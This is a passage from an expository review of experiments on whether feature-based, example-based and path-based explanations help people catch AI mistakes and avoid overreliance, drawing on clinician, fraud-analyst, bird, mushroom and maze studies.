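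- **Experiment 3:** People first estimated every price alone, and only then saw the model. The weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected the mistake.
- **Experiment 4:** The original result returned. But when a red message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, everyone corrected the price more and seeing the weights no longer had a significant effect.

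The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Seeing the weights did help people understand the model. With a two-feature formula, they were better at predicting its estimate for a new apartment, but this didn't help them notice when the model was wrong.

Professionals did no better with image explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half saw only the AI's predictions, and the other half also saw heatmaps of the areas the AI had used. For three of the six patients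 with AI help, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

| Clinicians' accuracy, compared with 73% without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an interview for MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jabbour said that the team had meant the flaw to be obvious, because the heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. For the age-based model, these included bones, whose density changes with age. The team had expected clinicians to notice the flaw and discount the predictions. The experiment was an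 online survey. Clinicians with a real patient might look longer, but they might also have less time.

The newer studies mostly agree. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases with help from two standard risk-prediction models. They compared giving no explanation with giving one of eight versions of SHAP, shown as a bar chart with short written reasons. None of the eight made the analysts more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident in their decisions. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but their accuracy results don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so they can't show that overreliance rose. The versions that scored better on standard automatic tests, including tests of faithfulness, weren't reliably the ones that people found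 clearer or more useful.

In a preregistered experiment on house prices, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people who saw ordinary SHAP explanations tended to stay closer to the AI's estimate. Adding a second SHAP display, designed to highlight information that complemented people's own judgement, didn't have this effect. This suggests that the choice of features to show may matter, and that those with the largest weights are not necessarily the most useful.

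Some evidence also favours explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the data from Bansal and colleagues and from an experiment on spotting deceptive texts. In the deception task, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. This may be because people deferred to the AI, which is much better at such tasks. In two experiments on fake hotel reviews listed by Bansal and colleagues, people alone were right 51% to 55% of the time and the AI 86% to 87%. The reanalysis also estimates that ideal use of the explanations could raise accuracy by roughly 10% in one task and 15% in the other, compared with the AI's prediction alone. The explanations therefore seem to contain useful information that people mostly fail to use.

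A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. This would reduce overtrust in the error-prone systems, but the benefit didn't appear in every study, and clinicians often couldn't tell which individual recommendations were wrong.

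### Why accurate weights can mislead

A weight shows what the model used, but not whether the model should have used it. "$350,000 for each bathroom" accurately describes the formula and sounds reasonable, but a buyer can only see the problem by knowing that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. Bansal and colleagues mention a medical model that treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts who saw this suspected that the model had learned a misleading correlation, but a patient might have accepted it.

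Weights also can't show which features the model leaves out. The apartment formula failed because it left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and a feature the model doesn't use has no bar in the chart. A traveller who sees four sensible reasons for a hotel can't tell from them that the assistant never checked for building work next door.

A single number per feature also hides the effect of combinations. In the Shapley example, price alone adds 0.3 and quietness alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.7. SHAP splits the extra 0.2 from the combination equally between the two. A traveller who reads "price: +0.4" might assume that the estimate would fall by 0.4 without the price information, but it would fall by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4. The same problem occurs with text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model for which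 the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. Colouring the name in each place doesn't show that the match mattered.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object more generally to explanations that use a second, simpler model. They argue that if the simple model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original, and if it doesn't, users can't be sure that it describes what the original did. They would rather have experts verify the AI's outputs. The objection has some force against LIME, though an imperfect approximation can still expose a serious flaw. It also can't explain the apartment results, since those participants saw the exact formula and better faithfulness alone would not have helped them.

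### When users noticed an irrelevant feature

The usual reply is that weights can expose a feature that is plainly irrelevant to the question. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a program they had deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training photos stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed its answers for ten photos, including two wrong answers, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students saw the answers first without explanations, then with the influential parts of each photo visible.

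| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the program | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Overtrust clearly fell, but the experiment was small and had no separate group that looked at the photos twice without explanations. Some of the change may have come from seeing the photos a second time.

People without such training have noticed irrelevant features too. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly sorted 94% of held-out posts from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program's accuracy dropped to 57.3% on websites about the two subjects. The researchers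 then asked online workers with no machine learning expertise to mark words that the program should ignore. After three rounds of a few minutes each, the retrained programs did much better on the websites.

The students and the online workers succeeded where the clinicians failed, and expertise doesn't seem to explain the difference. Snow and message headers are easier to recognize as irrelevant than a patch of bone on an X-ray, but the tasks also differed. The students had to say how the program worked and whether they trusted it, and the workers had to look for bad words. Both groups saw explanations of several decisions, so they could notice a pattern. The clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and the explanation was one more thing to look at. Someone who asks a chat assistant for a hotel is in much the same position as the clinicians, with one recommendation to judge and no particular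 reason to investigate how the assistant works.

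## Example-based explanations and how they compare with feature-based ones

Someone with a single recommendation to judge has nothing to compare it with. Example-based explanations supply the comparison, and there are two main kinds:

- **Typical cases**, or prototypes, represent a whole category. An app that identifies a bird as a crow might show photos of typical crows.
- **Nearest neighbours** are the earlier cases most similar to the present one. The app might show the two photos in its training data that most resemble the user's photo.

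Typical cases help people judge whether something belongs in a category. If the user's bird has a grey hood and the typical crows don't, the app may be wrong. Nearest neighbours show how the AI has treated similar cases, and can also show whether it tends to get them wrong. Most experiments that compare examples with features have used neighbours.

### How developers find the neighbours

To find neighbours, developers turn each case into a list of numbers and calculate how far apart the lists are. The usual measure is Euclidean distance:

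> d(x, z) = √ Σ (xⱼ − zⱼ)²

Here *x* is the present case, *z* is an earlier one, and the sum runs over all their properties. The Hotel Corvina costs €140, is a ten-minute walk from the conference centre and stands on a quiet street, so a developer could write it as (140, 10, 1). The Hotel Brenner is (145, 12, 1), and the distance between them is √(5² + 2² + 0²), or about 5.4. A hotel on a noisy street with the same price and walking time as the Corvina would be (140, 10, 0), which is only 1 away. The formula would pick the noisy hotel as the closer match, even though the traveller wants to avoid noise. Developers can rescale the numbers to prevent this, but they then have to decide how much each property should count.

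For text, the numbers can be counts of each word. For images, developers often use the numbers that a neural network computes internally when it processes a photo. Two photos are neighbours if these numbers are similar, though a person may not find the photos similar. In an experiment in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, people tried to predict whether an image classifier would label a photo correctly. They did better when they saw the photo's neighbours, based on the network's internal numbers, and the improvement was related to how similar the neighbours were to the photo.

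Some simple programs decide by finding the most similar past cases, or neighbours, and taking a majority vote, so those neighbours are a faithful explanation of the decision. Most other models don't use neighbours to decide. Showing them to users still gives evidence of how the AI treats similar cases, which can be useful, but it doesn't reveal how the AI reached this decision.

### Why the true outcome matters

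An interface can show a neighbour, meaning a similar past case, with the AI's decision, the true outcome, both or neither. If it shows only the decision, users can judge whether the AI is consistent but not whether it was right. Showing a bad outcome, such as the noise complaint from the guest at the Brenner, warns users that the current recommendation may also turn out badly.

When an interface shows both the AI's decision and the actual outcome for each neighbour, users can see how often the AI was wrong on cases similar to the present one. If it was wrong on *w* of *k* neighbours, *w/k* is a rough estimate of its error rate on such cases. The estimate is very rough with two neighbours, since it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

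### An experiment in which examples did better

Chen and colleagues showed participants two neighbours, with both the AI's decisions and the true outcomes. Half of the 26 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half judged people's professions from online biographies. The AI for each task was a random forest, an older model that combines many decision trees. The models were right on about 81% of income cases and 75% of biographies in general, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 cases so that the AI was wrong on 6.

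Participants first judged all 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases again in a different order, thinking aloud, with the AI's prediction and an explanation. Eight cases came with feature-based explanations made with LIME and eight with the two neighbours. Copying the nearest neighbour's true outcome would have been right only 63% of the time on income and 60% on biographies, so the neighbours didn't give the answer away.

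The table gives the share of right answers. The rows that separate the AI's right and wrong predictions come from adding up the counts of individual decisions that Chen and colleagues published.

| | Alone | AI with features | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income, all cases** | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| **Biographies, all cases** | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
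| AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

The AI alone was right on 62.5% of these cases, so participants achieved complementary performance with example-based explanations on both tasks. When the AI was right, participants were more accurate with either type of explanation. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by about half with feature-based explanations and barely changed with example-based ones.

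Overreliance was still high with example-based explanations. In the income task, participants accepted 62% of the AI's mistakes when they saw example-based explanations, compared with 82% when they saw feature-based ones. The task had only two possible answers, so participants who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had accepted its mistake.

### How participants decided to override the AI

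From the recordings, Chen and colleagues identified three routes by which people came to reject a prediction.

One participant had a strong hunch about the answer because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and they ignored the AI's prediction of a low income. Feature-based explanations seemed to weaken such hunches, especially on biographies, where they coloured words in the text. One participant said the colours made them "think less", and another said the colours led them to scan the coloured words instead of reading. With example-based explanations, people could read the case first and look at the examples afterwards.

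**Knowledge about which details matter.** People shown feature-based explanations used this knowledge to check whether the AI had weighted details sensibly. They often found it hard to say how much weight a detail should get, and some rejected correct predictions because they disagreed slightly with a weight. People shown examples considered whether the examples were really similar to the case and what the differences implied. They sometimes learned something new. One participant noticed that a biography mentioned the same kind of prestigious art venues as the two example biographies, both of professors, and correctly rejected the AI's answer of "teacher".

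Participants noticed signs that the AI was unreliable more often with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones. Most noticed when the AI had been wrong about the neighbours, but few noticed when the feature bars for and against a prediction were nearly equal, which might have made the prediction look doubtful.

The published counts suggest that this last route explains most of the advantage of examples. Participants made 78 decisions with examples on cases that the AI got wrong:

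| AI's predictions for the two neighbours | Decisions | Right alone | Right with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |

When the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, participants rejected the AI's mistakes and also corrected some of their own. In the other 55 decisions, the number of right answers fell from 23 to 14, almost as steep a fall as with feature-based explanations (from 31 to 16 of 78). Examples therefore seem to have protected people mainly when they contained two visible AI mistakes, and otherwise to have misled them about as much as features did.

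In this experiment, two AI mistakes among the examples were a very reliable warning that the AI was wrong. They never appeared in the 130 decisions with examples where the AI was right, but they appeared in only 23 of the 78 where it was wrong. A single mistake was useless as a warning, because it appeared in 28% of decisions whether the AI was right or wrong. A more accurate AI would have made fewer mistakes on past cases, so there would be fewer to show.

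These counts are small and the cases in each row may differ in difficulty, so the counts can't prove that the warning caused the better decisions. But the recordings support that explanation, since most participants became eager to discredit the AI once they saw two mistakes.

People's preferences didn't match the results. Eleven participants preferred feature-based explanations, ten preferred example-based ones and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred features did better with examples. Several found features easier to take in, and some liked how the colours guided their attention.

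### What this experiment can support

The sample was small and unusual. The researchers recruited through Twitter and a large technology company, and 42% of participants considered themselves experts in machine learning. The improvement with examples over working alone was statistically significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07), and Chen and colleagues call the statistics exploratory. Talking aloud probably made people pay more attention to the explanations. Participants also saw every case twice, which might have improved their answers even without the AI.

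The study's most important limitation is that it had no prediction-only condition. A bare prediction might have lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes either more or less than examples did.

The study suggests that the example-based explanations it tested led to less overreliance than the feature-based ones. It doesn't show that either type reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, and its results suggest that the feature-based ones increased it. Deng and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but it supports only the narrower claim about how the two types compare.

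### Two experiments in which examples did worse

Larger experiments with a prediction-only condition had less favourable results. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether the main type of tree in an area was spruce or fir. Each person made 32 decisions, first alone and then with the AI's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation, which was either a ranking of the features, each feature's contribution to the prediction, neighbours (similar cases), or a counterfactual (a change to the case that would have changed the AI's prediction).

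*Are Explanations Helpful?* tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. Feature contributions met more of these aims than the other types of explanation on the reoffending task. On the forest task, which most people in a pilot study said they knew less about, many of the explanations met none. In *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2022 extension with three experiments, feature contributions kept their advantage on the more familiar task even when the model was complex.

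Researchers describe the 2021 study's results for feature-based explanations differently. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, write that these explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. Chen and colleagues list the study among those in which feature-based explanations increased overreliance. Both groups say that example-based explanations did no better than feature-based ones in that study.

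Casolin and colleagues ran their own test with 274 people, mostly psychology students and online workers, who identified birds in photos. The AI, an image-recognition network, was wrong on 5 of the 12 photos. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and could then revise their answer. They saw the prediction alone, with a SHAP heatmap, with the two nearest photos from the training data, or with heatmaps on those photos. The researchers didn't label the nearest photos with the true species or the AI's predictions, so that the example-based explanations wouldn't contain more information than the feature-based ones.

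| | Final accuracy | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

None of the explanations improved reliance compared with showing the prediction alone. Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw examples and found that these participants accepted correct advice significantly more often than the features group, but kept their own correct answers significantly less often than the prediction-only group. In terms of signal detection theory, examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. The differences appeared only among people who were at least as accurate as the AI without help,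 so the potential harm seems to have been greatest for people with some skill at the task.

A second part of the experiment helps explain the result. Participants saw four new photos and tried to guess the AI's prediction from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had predicted, people who saw examples guessed its prediction 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw features. The examples helped them work out the AI's prediction, but not whether it was right. If a network mistakes a sparrow for a finch, the nearest photos may well be finches that resemble the sparrow, which will look like confirmation to a user without labels or expert knowledge. Casolin and colleagues report that in an earlier bird study by Morrison and colleagues, experts were especially easy to mislead when the examples fitted the AI's wrong answer.

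### Neighbours against heatmaps on mushrooms

A series of experiments in Austria favours examples, and it does include a prediction-only condition. Participants imagined collecting mushrooms for a stew with an app called Forestly, which used an image-recognition network to identify species. They decided whether each mushroom was edible and whether to pick it. Every version of the app listed the most likely species, with a percentage for each and whether it was edible, and gave an overall edibility score. The prediction-only group therefore got more information than a bare answer.

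*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) tested a heatmap and neighbours together in an online experiment with 410 people. The group with explanations made better decisions than the group without, but a lesson on how the AI worked had no such effect. The team repeated the comparison with 328 visitors to an arts festival in Linz, who searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms, and got the same main result. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports that most of the visitors who talked to the team about the explanations said they had looked mainly at the neighbours.

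*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) divided 501 people into four groups to separate the effects. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw either heatmaps, neighbours, or concepts, which were heatmaps labelled with the mushroom characteristics that parts of the network responded to. Neighbours improved decisions the most. In their summary of the study, Casolin and colleagues say that heatmaps had no significant effect and that neighbours helped people only when the AI was wrong. An explanation has to help in those cases if it is to reduce overreliance.

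The benefit varied from one mushroom to another. Before the experiment, the researchers had sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the prediction, and concerning ones, which suggested that something was wrong, such as a heatmap that highlighted only the background. Explanations worked best when a concerning one came with a wrong prediction or a reassuring one with a right prediction. The researchers deliberately included both kinds. In a real app, nobody selects the explanations this way, so how much they help will depend on how often they look concerning when the AI is wrong.

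### Why the results differ

The four studies used very different examples:

| Study | Task | Examples | Could users see the AI's past mistakes? | Examples compared with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Incomes, professions | Two neighbours, with AI predictions and true outcomes | Yes | Better |
| Wang and Yin | Reoffending, forests | Two cases from different categories, both of which the AI got right | No | Worse |
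| Casolin and colleagues | Birds | Two neighbours without labels | No | More right advice accepted, no clear gain on wrong advice |
| Humer and colleagues | Mushrooms | One neighbour for each likely species, with its edibility | No | Better |

Chen and colleagues attribute Wang and Yin's result to the choice of examples. The AI had been right about every example, so participants never saw it fail on a similar case. Wang and Yin also always showed one case from the category the AI had predicted and one from another category, so the examples may not have been very similar to the case being judged. This fits the counts from Chen and colleagues' own experiment, where examples helped little unless they revealed two mistakes.

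The mushroom result needs another explanation, because its neighbours didn't reveal past mistakes either. The examples probably helped people identify the mushroom for themselves by showing a real specimen of each species on the AI's list. If the app identified a death cap as a parasol mushroom, the user could compare their photo with pictures of both, provided the death cap was also on the list. In the bird experiment, all participants already had a reference photo of every species. Two more photos, often of the species the AI had predicted, would have added less information and more support for the AI's prediction.

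How carefully people looked at the explanations may also matter. Chen and colleagues had participants talk through every decision. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people accepted fewer wrong predictions when shown typical cases than when shown features. Those participants had to rate how similar the examples were to the image, so they couldn't skip the explanation. Casolin and colleagues had no such requirement in their own study, and they suggested that the benefits Chen and colleagues found might disappear without one.

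No experiment has yet tested these explanations by varying one factor at a time. The best test would show the same neighbours with and without the AI's past decisions and the true outcomes, and include a group that sees only the AI's prediction. Some comparisons also find no difference between feature-based and example-based explanations. Casolin and colleagues mention a clinical study by Du and colleagues in which people accepted the AI's recommendations about equally often with either type.

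### What a chat assistant could show

All these AI systems sorted cases into fixed categories, and their training data contained the right answers. A chat assistant answers open-ended questions, many of which have no single right answer, and it usually has no record of how its past advice turned out. Its developers therefore have to find examples elsewhere.

Example-based explanations could use the training data if the assistant has a narrow job, such as sorting complaints by urgency. *Wrapper Boxes* (2024) proposes combining a neural network with a simple method such as nearest neighbours. The network turns each text into numbers, and the simple method then makes the decision from a known set of training examples, which the interface can show to the user. The system uses these examples to decide, unlike the neighbours shown in most experiments. The approach is hard to apply to a paragraph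 of advice, because most of a chat model's training text isn't a set of past cases with decisions and outcomes.

A bank of test questions would come closer to what worked for Chen and colleagues. Developers already test assistants on questions with known answers, and they could save the results and show users those for the questions most similar to their own. Someone who asks about a child's dose of a medicine might then see that the assistant got two similar questions wrong. Developers would need to rerun the tests for every new model, which may make different mistakes. They would also need a good measure of similarity. Two questions about the same medicine may look similar even if one asks for a simple fact and the other requires a calculation that the assistant often gets wrong.

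An assistant can also make up an example, such as a family with similar needs who enjoyed the hotel. This may make the advice easier to understand, but it is a written explanation that provides no evidence of the assistant's accuracy. The example describes no real decision or outcome, and a language model can invent one just as easily for a bad hotel.

Users can create a more informative comparison by changing one detail and asking again. A participant in Chen and colleagues' study wanted to do this to see whether the AI's prediction would change. The traveller could start a new conversation, leave out the complaint about traffic noise and keep everything else the same. If the assistant still recommends the Corvina, the quiet street may have mattered less than the assistant claimed. The traveller would still need another way to find out whether the hotel is any good.

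## Path-based explanations: showing the steps to the decision

The traveller could also check the path from 212 hotels in Vienna to the Corvina for a step that seems wrong. The form of such a path depends on the system.

A path-based explanation can show the route through a decision tree, a program that asks a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next. For the Corvina, the route might be "€150 or less? Yes. Within a 15-minute walk? Yes. On a quiet street? Yes. Recommend." The route is the whole calculation, so the explanation is faithful. Few current systems are this simple. Even in the random forests that Chen and colleagues used, each tree had its own route.

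**A chain of links in a knowledge graph.** A knowledge graph is a database of people, products and other things, together with the relationships between them. Pla Karidi and Pitoura (2024), in *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders*, give this example from a film recommender:

> User 1 → *Ulysses' Gaze* → Theo Angelopoulos → *The Beekeeper*

The explanation for recommending item *i* to user *u* can be written as a path (u, v₁, v₂, …, vₖ, i), where the graph must link each pair of neighbours. The recommender can then turn the path into a sentence, as Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues describe in *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (2023). For example, if a user liked one film directed by Angelopoulos and the system recommends another, the sentence might be "You liked another film by this director."

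**A sequence of dialogue moves.** An assistant can describe how the conversation led to its suggestion: "I asked about your budget, and you said €150. I asked about your last hotel, and you mentioned noise. I then looked for quiet streets and suggested the Corvina." The traveller can scroll up and confirm that all this happened but, as with a reasoning trace, can't confirm that it affected the suggestion.

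### Paths the system followed and paths found afterwards

Some recommenders choose an item by moving through the graph. *Explainable Knowledge Graph-based Recommendation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2019) presents one that starts at the user and repeatedly chooses a link to follow, having been trained with rewards to learn which links to choose. The path therefore records how the system reached the item, but it doesn't show why the system chose one link over another, such as a shared director over a shared genre.

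Other recommenders turn each user and item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and recommend the items whose numbers are most similar to the user's. They don't follow a path to the recommendation, but developers can search the graph afterward for one that connects the user to the recommended item. In a well-connected graph, developers will usually find a path even if the recommendation is bad.

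Purificato, Manikandan and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Explainable Interfaces for a Knowledge Graph-Based Recommender System*, describe a system that suggests research papers in this way. It ranks each paper *w* for a user *u* by an average of three similarity scores:

> sim(u, w) = ⅓ · (simₜ + simₐ + sim_d)

The three scores come from the parts of the graph that cover topics, interests and activities, and departments. When the user clicks on a paper, one version of the interface shows a path to it, although the system ranked the paper by the average of the three scores. Another version shows a bar chart of the scores, which is closer to what the system computed.

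There may also be many paths to choose from. *Post Processing Recommender Systems with Knowledge Graphs for Recency, Popularity, and Diversity* (2022) covers how to select which one to show after the recommender has run. A path through a recent and popular film may be easier to recognize, but it isn't necessarily the one that most influenced the recommendation.

Some newer systems use language models to write the paths. Pla Karidi and Pitoura mention two, PLM-Rec and PEARLM. PLM-Rec can produce paths that go beyond the links in the graph, so a user might see a connection that the database doesn't contain. PEARLM prevents this by using only links that exist, but a true fact about a director can still be a poor reason to watch a film.

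Making paths easier to read can also make them less faithful. Pla Karidi and Pitoura propose combining the paths for several recommendations into one summary. In their example, three paths with a total of 13 links become a summary with six links. One of the paths started from *Landscape in the Mist*, but the summary omits this film and connects the same recommendation to the user through *Ulysses' Gaze*. They tested the summaries with automatic measures, such as length and variety.

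Automatic tests can show whether paths to good and bad recommendations look different. Liu's master's thesis, *Path-Level Explainability in Knowledge Graph Recommenders* (2026), compared recommenders that follow paths, recommenders that use embeddings, and hybrids. Relevant and irrelevant recommendations differed most clearly in how well their explanations matched reference explanations, and less in measures such as popularity, diversity and faithfulness. Users don't have a reference explanation when they are deciding, so they would have to recognize a bad recommendation from the path itself.

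### Five experiments with mazes

The best evidence that a path can help people catch an AI's mistakes comes from maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023). Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in some conditions, showed a path to it. The path was correct when the suggested exit was right, but went through a wall when the exit was wrong.

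The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Participants first practised alone and with the AI, and learned the right answer after each maze. In the main part, they saw the AI's suggestion from the start and got no feedback. The researchers didn't tell them how accurate the AI was.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers compared | Effect on overreliance |
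|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | A drawn path with the AI's answer alone | No clear effect in easy or medium mazes, lower with the path in hard ones |
| 2 | 340, of whom 170 were new | A drawn path with a path in words | Lower with the drawn path in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | Paths that made mistakes more or less obvious, in hard mazes | 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
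| 4 | 114 | Bonuses of 50 cents and 1 cent per correct maze, in hard mazes | Lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to have a path | Not measured |

Experiments 2 and 3 reused data from earlier participants, so the total is 731 people.

In **experiment 1**, easy mazes had a grid of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Without a path, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted it would help in medium ones. In hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and made people's final answers more accurate.

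The published values are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. For the drawn path, the estimated reduction was 0.16 in easy mazes, 0.92 in medium mazes and 1.74 in hard mazes. Only the range for hard mazes, 0.89 to 2.76, excluded zero. The range for medium mazes was −0.31 to 2.08, so the path may have helped there too, but the result is inconclusive.

**Experiment 2** replaced the drawn path with directions such as "left, up, right, up". The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace each move on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn path. The directions made no difference at any level of difficulty compared with the AI's answer alone.

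In experiment 3, one new group saw a path that stopped when it hit a wall, and another saw a path that turned blue from that point. The path that stopped reduced overreliance compared with the answer alone, but wasn't clearly better than the ordinary drawn path. Nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong answer, but that group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong answers, for a total of about 45 decisions.

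The blue path shows what happens when a mistake is obvious, but it would be hard to build into a real system. The simulated AI coloured its path correctly because the researchers knew where the walls were. A system that could detect its own illegal moves could avoid making them. A separate program might be able to mark mistakes that the AI can't detect, if the rules are as clear as they are in a maze.

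**Experiment 4** tested whether people would check more carefully if they had more to gain. Each participant worked for the 1-cent bonus in one half and the 50-cent bonus in the other. The researchers added one more wrong answer so that both halves had the same number, which lowered the AI's accuracy to about 75%. People accepted fewer wrong answers when working for the larger bonus. The drawn path again reduced overreliance in hard mazes.

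Experiment 5 measured how much people valued the path. They could work with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits, or with the answer and a path for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice, moving towards the amount at which the person would be equally happy with either option. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for a drawn path than for one in words. But the drawn path hadn't clearly reduced overreliance in medium mazes. People may value an explanation because it makes the work easier, whether or not it helps them catch mistakes.

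### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by arguing that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh effort against the benefits. People can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or they can work on the problem themselves, either alone or by checking the AI's explanation. They are more likely to check when it takes much less effort than doing the whole task and when they have a lot to lose from a mistake.

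Some simple arithmetic shows why the same drawn path could matter in a hard maze and not in an easy one. Suppose solving a maze takes *d* seconds, following the AI's path takes *c* seconds, and the AI is wrong with probability *p*. Without a path, the only way to check the answer is to solve the maze, which takes *d*. With a path, a careful person spends *c* seconds checking and solves the maze only if the path fails, so the average effort is *c* + *p* · *d*. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the effort might look like this (the times are invented):

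| | Solving the maze | Following the path | Average effort with the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, drawn path | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 seconds |
| Hard maze, drawn path | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 seconds |
| Hard maze, path in words | 100 seconds | 75 seconds | 75 + 0.2 × 100 = 95 seconds |

The drawn path saves 70 seconds in the hard maze and nothing in the easy one, and the path in words saves very little time. The bonus instead changes how much people gain by correcting the AI. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes, so correcting every mistake was worth an average of 0.25 cents per maze at the low rate and 12.5 cents at the high rate.

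The researchers also use this account to explain why earlier studies found no benefit from explanations. They suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were too easy to need an explanation, and that the explanations for the law school questions took too much effort to follow.

This account is plausible, but it can fit many results after the fact because it doesn't specify in advance how hard a task has to be. For example, when the path had no clear effect in medium mazes, the researchers suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough.

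They gave a similar reason for the results of two earlier experiments, which they had preregistered but stopped early because the effect didn't appear to be large. They didn't publish the figures. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one paragraph (easy) or five (hard), and the AI's explanation highlighted its answer in the text. Many said they had skimmed or searched for key words, so five paragraphs may not have been much harder than one. Still, looking up an answer in a text is closer to what people do with a chat assistant than solving a maze is, and the benefit didn't show up in these experiments.

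*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation of users who influence one another, gives the account limited support. In the riskiest conditions, the effort needed to verify answers was one of the two strongest influences on overreliance. But in one test, with a poor AI and hard tasks, making verification easier didn't reduce the harm from overreliance. When verification was highly visible, almost all the simulated users verified. The study had no human participants and its results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that people may need a reason to check as well as an easy way to do it.

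### When every step looks right

In the maze experiments, an answer was always wrong if its path went through a wall and always right if the path was legal. Participants could learn both rules during practice, but neither holds outside the maze task.

An answer can be good even if the steps shown for it contain a mistake. Fok and Weld point out that an illegal path through a maze doesn't prove that no legal path exists. If an assistant recommends a good hotel but gets the walking time wrong, a traveller who finds the mistake may reject the hotel unnecessarily.

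A path can also follow the rules and still lead to the wrong answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. The AI names an exit and draws a path to it that crosses no walls. Anyone can confirm this in seconds, but doing so doesn't show whether another exit is closer. They predict that people and the AI wouldn't do better together than either alone with this explanation, but would if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. Nobody has reported testing this with people.

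The cost-benefit account has to distinguish following the path, which takes little effort, from verifying the answer, which still takes a lot. If users mistake one for the other, they will follow the path, find nothing wrong and accept the answer with more confidence than before. A path that looks legal but is wrong could therefore increase overreliance.

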